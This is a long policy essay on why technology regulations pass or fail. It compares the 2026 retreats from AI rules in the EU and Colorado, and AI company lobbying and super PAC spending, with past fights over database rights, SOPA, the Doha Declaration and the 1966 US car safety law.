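Businesses have kept asking for more time. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Technology and banking groups also objected to the tight schedule, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The attorney general's staff had already offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber replied that such a promise does not bind future enforcement. Its complaint about timing was also reasonable, because the state will publish the final rules only shortly before companies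 must follow them.

The federal campaign against the law continued after its repeal. In July, the Trump administration cited the 2024 act in a proposal aimed at state AI laws, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

### Did lobbying cause the retreats?

Unfinished standards best explain why the EU delayed its high-risk rules. The standards bodies had missed both deadlines before the Commission proposed any change, and some governments had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. But neither problem can explain the lower fines for mid-sized companies, or why Colorado's law, which did not depend on European standards, lost duties similar to those in the EU's high-risk rules.

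Companies could in theory have caused the shortage of standards. Birhane and colleagues cite investigations that found the technology industry had outsized influence over how standards develop. The Commission's original proposal would have given companies a reason to delay the standards, because it tied the start of the high-risk rules to the standards being ready, with December 2027 as the latest start date for some of those rules. The final text removes that incentive by setting fixed dates. Nothing published shows that anyone deliberately delayed the standards.

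Fear of falling behind fits more of the changes. The European Commission's memorandum on the Omnibus presented the amendments as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive and reduce the regulatory burden. One retreat can also encourage another. Goodwin links Colorado's repeal to the same worries about overregulation that lay behind the federal attack on state laws and the EU's delay.

Some of the compliance problems were real. The Colorado act's own sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, called it "pretty aggressive" and told CBS News (2026) that he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time. Byte Back (2026) lists the problems as the act's broad scope, its burden on businesses and uncertainty about how to comply. These are good reasons to narrow a vague duty of care but weaker reasons to delete impact assessments, which a legislature could have limited to large companies or the riskiest uses.

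In Colorado, businesses asked for more time after a postponement and a much narrower law, which is consistent with lobbying. Lobbying may also explain why the EU moved machinery out of the AI Act's main rules but kept medical devices in, though machinery law does overlap with the Act. The public record mostly shows companies asking for changes and welcoming them, which is weaker evidence of their influence than a draft amendment in a company's own words would be. European banks, for example, welcomed the delay in the Act's high-risk rules (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

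The simplest version of the lobbying explanation does not fit the duties that survived. The EU kept its rules for general-purpose models, which fall on a few very rich companies, and postponed rules that fall on thousands of banks, employers and manufacturers. General-purpose models also lack official standards, and the Commission has not requested any, but it began enforcing their rules on time, using the code of practice as a substitute. By then, most of the relevant developers had signed the code and were carrying it out, so they had made the kind of investment Patashnik describes.

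The number of opponents may therefore matter as much as their wealth. A bank or a machine maker has local employees and can call a member of parliament, while most frontier developers are American and employ few European voters. But the EU also made its choice in a year of alarming incidents involving frontier models, and might have been more willing to postpone those duties if there had been fewer incidents.

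## When industries oppose each other

Rich companies stood on both sides of the dispute over patent reviews. When that happens, the two sides may block each other, or they may strike a deal that everyone else has to accept. American copyright law mostly came from such deals. A long fight over databases ended in stalemate instead. That fight is relevant to AI safety law because AI companies also disagree about how far the law should go.

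### The database bills

In 1991 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Feist*, a case about telephone directories, that copyright does not cover facts. A publisher can own a creative selection or arrangement of facts, but gets no copyright for the work of collecting them. By contrast, the European Union's 1996 Database Directive gave publishers a 15-year right to stop others from extracting a substantial part of a database, even if nothing in it was creative. *Armageddon on the Potomac* (Band, 1999) explains that the European Commission wanted to help an industry that lagged behind its American rivals.

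Some publishers wanted the same right in the United States. They argued that *Feist* had exposed them to copying, and that the EU would protect American databases only if Congress protected European ones. An American publisher could also qualify for EU protection through a European subsidiary, which weakened the second argument. A 1996 bill offering 25 years of protection did not pass. In October 1997 Representative Howard Coble introduced another, H.R. 2652.

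Its main supporters included Reed Elsevier, Thomson, the American Medical Association and the New York Stock Exchange. All of them controlled the sources of their information or had special access to them. Only the Exchange, for example, had a complete record of the trades on its own floor. Bloomberg and Dun & Bradstreet, which combined other people's data into new products, expected to pay more for that data. So did AT&T and MCI, which used a lot of data in their operations. Scientists feared losing the freedom to build on one another's results.

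When an industry explained how the bill would hurt it, the House granted that industry an exemption and kept the bill's basic structure. Industries too poorly organised to ask for an exemption got none, much as in the copyright conferences.

On 19 May 1998 House leaders moved the vote forward by several hours. The bill passed by voice vote in a nearly empty chamber, with one opponent present. Coble then attached it to the bill that became the DMCA, so that the Senate could no longer ignore it. Band represented computer companies that opposed the bill, so he is not a neutral witness, but the main events are a matter of record.

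Orrin Hatch, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, made the two sides negotiate for three weeks that August. The opponents would accept a ban on copying whole databases, but the publishers also insisted on controlling later uses of their data. Meanwhile, the Justice Department concluded that the bill was probably unconstitutional, and ten senators asked Hatch to leave it out. He dropped it after the publishers rejected a third draft from his staff. Coble agreed in return for keeping a section that protected boat hull designs.

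In 1999 the opponents backed a bill of their own. Band and Kono describe it in *The Database Protection Debate in the 106th Congress* as a narrow ban on selling a duplicate of someone else's database in direct competition with the original. The House Commerce Committee approved that bill, while the Judiciary Committee approved a new version of Coble's. House leaders told the committees to agree on a text, but the committees never did, and both bills died.

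The two committees disagreed again five years later over two database bills, neither of which became law. Jeweler (2004) reports in *Protecting Noncreative Databases* that the Judiciary Committee approved the first in January 2004. In March the Commerce Committee recommended rejecting it and approved a narrower bill, which only the Federal Trade Commission could have enforced.

### Why Europe and America differed

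The EU and the United States considered similar rights at about the same time but reached opposite results, and opposition from other companies is one likely reason. Band and Kono say that the EU adopted its directive with relatively little public participation, whereas banks, internet companies, universities and libraries all joined the American debate. Some of those opponents hardly existed when the Commission began work in 1992, and Yahoo, which joined the debate in 1998, did not exist at all.

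But the United States and Europe differed in other ways. Opponents of the US bill had a constitutional argument that Europeans lacked, because *Feist* rested on the Constitution's copyright clause and the Justice Department also saw a conflict with free speech. The American database industry was already thriving, so publishers could not easily claim that it needed rescuing. Two of the bill's most important supporters, the Anglo-Dutch Reed Elsevier and the Canadian Thomson, were also foreign-owned.

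Constitutional doubts might have stopped Coble's broad bill even without lobbying. They are a weaker explanation for the failure of the narrow bill, which opponents of the broad bill supported. Each group had the backing of a powerful committee and could block the other's bill but not pass its own.

The United States seems to have lost little by not having a database right. The EU evaluated its directive after ten years and again later, and found no discernible effect on the number of databases European companies produced.

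### The Digital Future Coalition

Many of the opponents worked together in the Digital Future Coalition (1996–2002), which combined libraries and legal scholars with makers of computers and video recorders and had 42 member organisations at its peak. The companies had money and experienced lobbyists, while the libraries had a good reputation and local supporters. "There's a librarian in every district," one insider told Bello and Aufderheide for *Information Activism in the First Digital Copyright Decade* (2020).

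Writers disagree about whether the coalition achieved anything. In *Digital Copyright*, Litman wrote of its "failure" to win "any concessions of substance" in the DMCA. In her account, public-interest groups never became real players in copyright negotiations. Bello and Aufderheide, who worked from the coalition's archive, credit it with blocking the database right and with changing the DMCA more than anyone noticed at the time.

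Litman has the better case on the DMCA negotiations. Telephone and internet companies stopped working with the coalition in April 1998, once they had won protection from lawsuits over their users' infringement. Other companies then sought their own exemptions in closed meetings that left out the nonprofits. Band, who negotiated for some of those companies, recalled that everyone expected to "drop off" after getting an exemption.

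Her verdict looks harsher with hindsight. In the last hours of the talks, a lawyer for the libraries improvised the clause that lets people request permission every three years to bypass digital locks. Few people in the room expected much from it, but security researchers, film-makers and independent repair shops have since used it. Applicants still have to spend time and money in each round.

The archive supports a stronger claim about databases. In the summer of 1998, two coalition members noticed that the House was merging the database bill with the DMCA, and they warned the others. Band then persuaded electronics makers to keep fighting, even though the combined bill already contained the exemptions they wanted. Another activist, Jamie Love, realised that the bill might make newspapers pay sports leagues for statistics, and this turned some publishers against it. The US Chamber of Commerce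 eventually opposed it too.

Bello and Aufderheide interviewed 12 of the coalition's leaders but only three representatives of copyright owners, and people tend to remember their own part in a victory. The legal scholar Mark Davison credits established scientific bodies such as the National Research Council, though two scholars from the coalition had advised the Council. The emails and meeting notes make it likely that the coalition mattered, but they cannot show that Hatch would otherwise have kept the bill. Librarians and scholars beat the publishers while Bloomberg and the electronics makers were on their side, but they got much less from the DMCA after their commercial allies had settled.

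### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's proposals

AI companies disagree in public more than the early copyright industries did. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, while several business associations opposed the bill or asked for amendments. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes campaign groups with ties to OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who support them.

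A company that supports regulation may still write a weak bill. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which may be hard to prove before anyone has used it. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

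In November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules that go further than the October draft in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The essay leaves open the definitions and penalties that Congress would need in a bill.

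*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Rivals had been friendlier to Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that leaders of all the major AI companies called in September for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump answered that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Divisions also exist within companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the September call, although its president was a major donor to a campaign group that favoured light regulation.

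### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sacks's accusation has a well-known theory behind it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle wrote about laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, without the two groups having to meet.

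The R Street Institute applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that companies may share their concerns. But it argues that a sincere campaign can still produce a law that protects large companies from competition. It would rather leave much of the oversight to insurers and voluntary standards bodies.

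Established companies can gain by raising rivals' costs, which means accepting an expense because it hurts competitors more. In an invented example, a large developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, and a small one has revenue of $100 million and a profit of $8 million. If a new law requires a yearly audit that costs each company $10 million, the large developer spends 0.02% of its revenue on the audit, while the small one goes from a profit to a $2 million loss.

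1. The audit costs the large developer 0.02 percent of its revenue and the small one 10 percent.
2. The small developer now loses $2 million a year, so it closes.
3. Half of its sales, $50 million, move to the large developer, which keeps 30 percent of that as profit, or $15 million.
4. After paying for its own audit, the large developer is $5 million a year better off.

A size threshold reverses the result. If the law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, the small developer stays in business and the large one pays for an audit without gaining any customers.

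| Rule | Large developer's annual profit | Small developer's annual profit |
|---|---|---|
| No audit duty | No change | $8 million |
| Audits for everyone | Rises by $5 million | None, because it closes |
| Audits above $500 million in revenue | Falls by $10 million | $8 million |

The large developer benefits from the universal rule only if it picks up more than a third of its rival's sales. The threshold also imposes a large expense on companies that barely cross it. A company that keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit and grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue would owe $10 million for an audit. It would need about $549 million in revenue to make as much profit as it did at $499 million. Legislators could avoid this jump by phasing in the audit requirement.

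Under the theory, a developer trying to hurt smaller rivals would oppose size thresholds. Anthropic instead proposed the $100 million threshold that California's committee adopted for SB 53. An audit fee also would not drive out Anthropic's most important competitors, such as OpenAI and Google. By R Street's own account, five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with another ten close behind.

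The waiting period in Amodei's plan could affect competition much more than an audit would. If the law compared each new model with the developer's own previous one, every company would have to wait in turn. If it compared the model with the best one on the market, the leader would have to wait while others caught up. Whether the plan favours Anthropic depends on which comparison the law uses, and nobody has defined that yet.

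Professions threatened by AI could be bootleggers, as well as AI developers. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a critique of an early draft of SB 1047, raises this concern. If parents began replacing schools with AI tutors, a teachers' union could press the state's AI regulator to investigate the models behind them, and a regulator with few catastrophes to prevent might welcome the work. The draft would have let the regulator decide which modified models the law covered, with no minimum cost. This risk is a good reason to define a regulator's powers narrowly, but a weaker reason to have no regulator, because a legislature reacting to a scandal could pass something broader.

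A law is also not bad just because bootleggers profit from it. Sunday closing laws might have reduced drinking even though bootleggers gained from them, and an audit might prevent an accident even if it also helps a large developer. Under the definition Wei and colleagues use, Sacks would have to show both that the proposals would benefit Anthropic and that they would harm the public.

### Rival campaign groups in the 2026 elections

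The disagreement spread to election campaigns in 2026, when two networks of super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) supported opposing policies. The table draws on *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and a national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
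| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections |
| Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores, the New York legislator who introduced the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost in June to Micah Lasher. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million on his race, slightly less than Stan's figures imply, and $50.7 million on all primaries.

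Leading the Future defeated the candidate it opposed but did little to weaken support for his policy. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The attack may still have frightened legislators elsewhere who were thinking of sponsoring a safety bill, but they could also see that another group had spent almost twice as much defending the candidate.

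*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counts $79 million spent by all the AI groups on 68 seats, with $50.2 million of it helping Democrats. Little of this went to close races in November. Leading the Future's largest spending in a close race went to supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the group's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at just under $4.1 million.

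Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, but $960,000 on the primary campaign of an Alabama Republican who then lost in November. Stan cites a *Fortune* tally showing that most Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost. Democrats won both chambers easily that year, so these results are weak evidence of how voters felt about AI regulation.

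Campaign groups' success rates are even less informative, because a group can raise its rate by giving money to candidates who are certain to win. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which Leading the Future resembles, reported winning about 92 percent of its races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

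Leading the Future's donor troubles are better evidence that the strategy failed. Hashim and Irwin report that the group received no new donations from July to September, and that Brockman withdrew a $25 million gift after OpenAI staff protested. The group even spent $200,000 supporting a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less and companies to soften their opposition to regulation. If he is right, a deal among the companies becomes more likely.

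### Which disagreements last

Disagreements between industries tend to last when neither side can satisfy the other with an exemption. Bloomberg relied on reusing other people's facts, and a bill that exempted everyone who reused facts would have given the publishers very little. In the DMCA talks, by contrast, copyright owners could give telephone companies the protection they wanted and still get their own ban.

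AI audits could produce a lasting disagreement of the first kind. A developer that already pays for outside audits gains if the law makes its competitors pay too, and exempting them would remove that gain. The developer has much less reason to defend a regulator's power to block its models, or a rule that auditors publish their findings. Every developer keeps more freedom or more secrets if those provisions are weak, so rivals can agree to weaken them without conceding anything. Anthropic supported SB 53, but its October draft still made it hard for the government to block a model.

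A stalemate leaves existing law in place. Facts stayed free to use in 2004 because they had been free before the publishers began lobbying. If AI companies and their allies blocked one another in Congress, there would be no federal duty to audit, but Illinois could keep requiring audits.

The companies could end such a stalemate by trading a federal override of state laws, which Leading the Future wants, for some of the federal duties that Amodei has proposed. The public would gain if the new duties were at least as strong as the state laws they replaced. Safety groups and state legislators would have the most reason to insist on duties that strong, but they could not count on being included in the negotiations. In 1998 the libraries' commercial allies began meeting copyright owners without the libraries just as the final terms were being settled.

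## When broad public interests won

In January 2012 a coalition of nonprofits, internet users and technology companies, much larger than the libraries' alliance of 1998, stopped two copyright bills that had strong support in both parties. Public campaigns had also won a World Trade Organization declaration on medicines in 2001 and a car safety law in 1966. Of the three, only the car safety law put new duties on an industry, which is what supporters of AI safety law want to do.

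### SOPA and PIPA

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and its Senate counterpart, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), targeted foreign websites that American copyright owners could not easily sue. Herman explains in *The Fight over Digital Rights* that a court could have ordered advertisers and payment companies to stop dealing with such a site, search engines to stop linking to it, and internet providers to stop connecting people who typed in its name. Film studios, record labels and the US Chamber of Commerce backed the bills.

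Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013), in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, reconstructed the campaign against them from 9,757 online stories. They mapped which sites linked to one another over 17 months, read the prominent stories and interviewed some of the people involved. They found three stages:

- September 2010 to mid-November 2011: technology news sites and a few nonprofits criticise the bills and an earlier version of them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, publishes a warning from 87 internet engineers. Senator Ron Wyden twice uses a "hold", which lets one senator delay a bill.
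- Mid-November 2011 to mid-January 2012: Reddit, Wikipedia, Google and other large sites join. On 22 December a single Reddit user starts a boycott of Go Daddy, which sells web addresses and supports SOPA. Go Daddy changes its position the next day.
- The week of 18 January: Wikipedia blacks out its English site for a day, and millions of people contact Congress. About a third of all the stories appear in this one week.

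The opponents also changed what the argument was about. The bills' supporters had said that piracy eliminated jobs, and many news stories repeated an estimate that it cost the country $58 billion a year. An analyst at the Cato Institute wrote an article rebutting that figure, and larger sites spread it. By January most of the online debate was about censorship.

The news organisation ProPublica counted 80 declared supporters and 31 declared opponents in Congress on 18 January, and 65 supporters and 101 opponents a day later. If nobody joined the supporters in that time, at most 15 of the 70 new opponents had switched sides, and at least 55 had not taken a public position before. The protest therefore seems to have mostly swayed members without a declared position. On 20 January the leaders of both chambers shelved the bills.

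Writers still disagree about who deserves credit for the victory. One view is that Google and Facebook had simply become rich enough to match Hollywood. *The Information Defense Industry and the Culture of Networks* emphasises the support of wealthy companies, but concludes that the reason for the victory is not entirely clear. The blog Copyhype points to a planning meeting that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, hosted in early November 2011. Google and Reddit took part, so companies were helping to plan the protests more than two months before the blackout.

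Herman gives most of the credit to nonprofits. By the organisers' count, more than 10 million people signed petitions, 8 million tried to phone Congress and 4 million sent emails. He argues that if Google had simply asked uninterested users for help, it might have got tens of thousands to act. Techdirt's *People Realizing That It Wasn't Google Lobbying That Stopped PIPA/SOPA* quotes a participant who called the protest "decentralized and organic". Techdirt was not a neutral source, because it had opposed the bills from the start. It also attracted more links than any other site in the study.

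Benkler and colleagues also side with the users, but their method was biased toward that answer. They counted links between public websites, so they missed private meetings and lobbying, and they left out Facebook and Twitter. The order of events suggests that the nonprofits and the large sites needed each other. After nonprofits had campaigned for more than a year, the bills still had more than twice as many declared supporters as opponents. Google had lobbied conventionally and, according to Herman, was badly outmatched. The nonprofits had an argument that people cared about, and the large sites could show it to almost everyone.

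### HIV medicines and the Doha Declaration

By the time of the 2001 campaign, TRIPS was already in force and required 20-year patents on medicines. A government could still issue a compulsory licence, which lets another company make a patented drug without the owner's consent, usually for a fee. But the government normally had to negotiate with the owner first, and the licensed company had to sell most of its output at home. A country with no drug factories therefore could not easily import the drug from a country that had issued a licence.

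Knowledge Ecology International's *What the 2001 Doha Declaration Changed*, a participant's account, describes how the campaign grew. In 1998 a group of 42 drug companies and trade associations sued South Africa over changes to its medicines law. The publicity was so damaging that they dropped the case in 2001. Early that year the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered Doctors Without Borders a three-drug HIV treatment for $350 per patient a year, which undermined the belief that poor countries could never afford treatment.

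The United States then weakened its own position. In January 2001 it had filed a WTO complaint over Brazil's licensing law, but that autumn, fearing more anthrax attacks, American officials threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Bayer cut the price. Beall and Kuhn (2012), in *Trends in Compulsory Licensing of Pharmaceuticals Since the Doha Declaration*, note that this looked like a double standard.

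When trade ministers met in Doha in November 2001, the campaign's demand fitted into one sentence. Doctors Without Borders (2001) and seven other groups backed wording from 71 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries that "nothing in the TRIPS Agreement shall prevent governments from taking measures" to protect public health. The ministers agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" such measures. The campaign's wording could have worked as an exemption from the treaty, whereas the final wording mainly guides how judges interpret it.

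Rich countries tried and failed to limit the declaration to HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, or to emergencies. *The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* credits the developing countries with keeping their coalition together throughout the talks, which stopped the EU and the United States from outmanoeuvring them. In *Reframing the Issue*, Sell calls the result puzzling because a coalition with no obvious power made large gains against multinational companies and their governments. Her title suggests that part of the explanation is how the issue was presented, since a patent is much harder to defend when it is seen as denying patients treatment than when it is seen as a trade rule.

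Estimates of how much the declaration changed in practice depend partly on which cases are counted. Beall and Kuhn found 24 cases between 1995 and mid-2011 in which a government issued a compulsory licence or openly considered one, and half of these ended in a licence. Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, also counted requests from outside government. They found 149 cases from 2001 to 2024, and governments issued a licence in 91 of them, or fewer than four a year worldwide.

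Governments can also lower drug prices by threatening to issue a compulsory licence, as Brazil did several times. *Does the political will exist to bring quality-assured and affordable drugs* (2019) reports that companies responded to governments' measures by cutting prices or agreeing to license their patents. The Doha Declaration also let the poorest countries ignore drug patents until 2016. The WTO later extended this to 2033, and most of these countries have used the exemption.

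The part meant for countries without drug factories achieved much less. In 2003, WTO members agreed to let companies export medicines made under a compulsory licence, but only one such export has gone ahead, from Canada to Rwanda. That export involved costly delays, and the drug still cost more than Indian versions.

Some of the progress came before the declaration. Beall and Kuhn found no cases from 1995 to 2000 but five in the months before the meeting, including the American and Canadian disputes over ciprofloxacin. Cipla had also made its offer by then. The campaign, cheap Indian drugs and foreign aid probably did more for patients than the declaration alone, though the declaration made governments and buyers safer from legal challenges. It left the 20-year patent term in place.

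### The 1966 car safety law

Car crashes killed about 49,000 Americans in 1965. Carmakers blamed drivers and roads, and the federal government had no general safety standards for cars. The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022) describes 11 hearings that Senator Ribicoff held between March 1965 and March 1966. One of his unpaid advisers was a young lawyer named Ralph Nader, who published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on car design, in November 1965.

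Shortly before Nader's book came out, General Motors arranged for private detectives to look for something that would discredit him. According to Weingroff (2021), in *A Moment in Time*, they asked his friends and relatives why he was not married and whether he was anti-Semitic. In February 1966 two men followed him into a Senate office building, where a guard noticed them. The head of General Motors apologised at a televised hearing in March, and the book, which had sold steadily but modestly, became a bestseller.

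President Johnson had already sent Congress a bill that month, so some kind of law was likely without the scandal. His bill only allowed the Commerce Secretary to set standards, but Congress required him to do so, with the first due by 31 January 1967. Time reported that a Ford vice president, speaking for the industry, had proposed that carmakers police themselves through a board of four company presidents and an outside chairman. Congress rejected this. The Senate passed the bill by 76 votes to 0 in June, and the House passed it in August. Weingroff gives the House vote as 317 to 0, while the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress gives it as 371 to 0, so one figure probably has two digits swapped.

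The industry did better on penalties. According to a June 1966 news report, Papers Past's *Safer-Car Legislation In U.S*, the Senate Commerce Committee dropped criminal penalties for car executives, as the industry had asked. The committee set fines of $1,000 for each unsafe car but capped them at $400,000 for a series of related violations, so a company that sold 100,000 cars with the same fault would pay $4 a car. Culpepper's work on salience would predict this result, since voters were following the scandal and the death toll but probably not the maximum fine.

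But the law had stronger enforcement tools than the fines. It banned the sale of cars that did not meet the standards, and a carmaker that could not sell its new model would lose far more than $400,000. It also let officials inspect factories and made manufacturers tell owners about safety defects.

The scandal made the public angry with General Motors, and without it Congress might have passed something closer to Johnson's weaker bill. But Congress might have had no detailed proposal ready if there had not also been a year of hearings. A campaign can organise hearings, but it cannot count on its opponent to make a mistake that helps it.

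### Blocking a bill and passing one

SOPA's opponents had an easier task than Nader and Ribicoff because blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one. A hypothetical bill that must clear six steps, such as committees and floor votes, with an 80 percent chance at each, has about a 26 percent chance of passing (0.8⁶). Opponents who cut the chance at one step to 20 percent reduce the overall chance to less than 7 percent. Supporters who make one step certain raise it only to 33 percent.

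Opponents of a bill can also win without agreeing on anything else. The groups against SOPA ranged from left-wing campaigners to libertarians and Tea Party activists, and they did not need a common policy on online piracy. Benkler and colleagues caution that the same methods might not work elsewhere, partly because the campaign only had to stop one bill on a subject that interested technically skilled people.

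The American climate bill of 2009 shows how hard it can be to pass a law even with broad support. *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* (Guber, 2020) describes the coalition behind it, which included environmental groups, the United Auto Workers and companies such as Ford and BP. The coalition spent nearly $100 million by some estimates, and it had a sympathetic president. The House passed the bill, but the Senate never voted on it.

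### Why diffuse interests sometimes win

Trumbull (2012) argues in *Strength in Numbers* that diffuse interests win more often than Olson's followers expect. He thinks their main difficulty is convincing legislators that their aims are more legitimate than the industry's, and that organising is a smaller obstacle. They succeed by forming a "legitimacy coalition", an alliance of activists, regulators and parts of industry that ties their demand to a wider public good, such as access to a product or protection from harm. He uses this to explain why industry has had less power over European farm policy and US drug policy than many people think.

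The argument fits the Doha campaign well, since activists worked with health officials and a generic drug maker and talked about access to medicines. It fits the car law less well because the carmakers were united in opposing mandatory standards, though Nader praised a few government researchers who shared his view.

Trumbull's argument is also more compatible with Olson's than it first appears. Olson accepted that large groups sometimes organise and asked what could make them do so. A persuasive cause may be one answer. The greater danger is circular reasoning, because people may call a coalition legitimate only after it has won. Forecasting requires conditions that an observer could check beforehand. The table compares the three victories and the failed climate bill on five possible conditions.

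| Condition | SOPA and PIPA | Doha Declaration | Car safety law | Climate bill (failed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes, once sites went dark | Yes, deaths from AIDS | Yes, 49,000 deaths a year | Weak, mostly in the future |
| Organised group that stays | Yes, digital rights groups | Yes, health groups and governments | Partly, Nader and a Senate subcommittee | Yes |
| Allied industry | Yes, internet companies | Yes, generic drug makers | No | Yes, some large companies |
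| Simple demand | Yes, drop the bills | Yes, one sentence | Yes, mandatory standards | No, a complex market in emission permits |
| Recorded vote | No, but a public list of positions | No, ministers agreed by consensus | Yes | Only in the House |

All three victories involved a visible harm and a simple demand, while the defeated climate bill had neither. Four cases are far too few to prove that these two conditions decide the outcome, especially since three were chosen because the public won. But the climate bill's defeat shows that money, organisation and business allies are not enough to win.

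A recorded vote seems useful but replaceable. It mainly lets voters see what their representatives did, and ProPublica's list did the same for SOPA before any vote took place.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

The clearest public victory in AI policy so far also came from a campaign to block legislation, in this case the budget bill's ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Under the version that reached the Senate floor, states that enforced their AI laws risked losing federal broadband funds. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the ban as the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Two White House technology advisers also supported it.

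The moratorium's opponents had little in common. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. The child-safety group Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, also opposed it. Governors wanted to keep their powers, and parents' groups wanted to keep laws that protect children. *Senate Passes OBBBA Without AI Moratorium, Preserving State Authority* quotes Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had organised the Republican governors, calling the result "a monumental win for state leaders".

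The ban's sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, nearly split this coalition. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected that the ban would undermine laws on children's online safety and privacy. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that she and Cruz agreed to cut it to five years and exempt certain state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell replied that the new version did nothing to protect children. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* quotes her calling it "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post.

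The deal collapsed during an all-night session. Blackburn then joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to delete the clause, and the Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes Senator Ed Markey as saying that Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to enrich technology billionaires.

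The margin makes the ban look less popular than it was. Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* reports that the result had looked different hours earlier. Once the compromise had failed, senators who had been willing to accept it had nothing to gain from going on record for a ban that was going to fail. The vote is good evidence that few senators wanted to defend the ban in public, but weaker evidence that 99 of them wanted states to regulate AI.

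Four of the five conditions were present. The coalition had a simple demand (delete the clause), a recorded vote, and state officials and campaign groups that would still be there the following year. Deepfakes and harm to children were easy for people to picture. The coalition lacked the fifth condition, a powerful industry on its side, but governors and attorneys general have offices, staff and access to senators, which may have made up for it.

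### Public support in late 2026

Supporters of new federal duties need Congress to act, and conditions look less favourable for that, although public opinion is on their side. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives its main finding in its title, and Common Sense Media said in 2025 that nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted both states and the federal government to make AI safe for families. The Common Sense Media figure may overstate support, because the group was campaigning at the time and a question about keeping families safe invites agreement.

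Polls like these measure how many people agree, but politicians also need to know how many would change their vote over the issue. If 70 percent of voters want stricter AI rules and 1 in 100 of them would switch, that is 0.7 percent of the electorate. If 10 percent oppose the rules and 1 in 10 of them would switch, that is 1 percent. A legislator could then gain votes by siding with the much smaller group.

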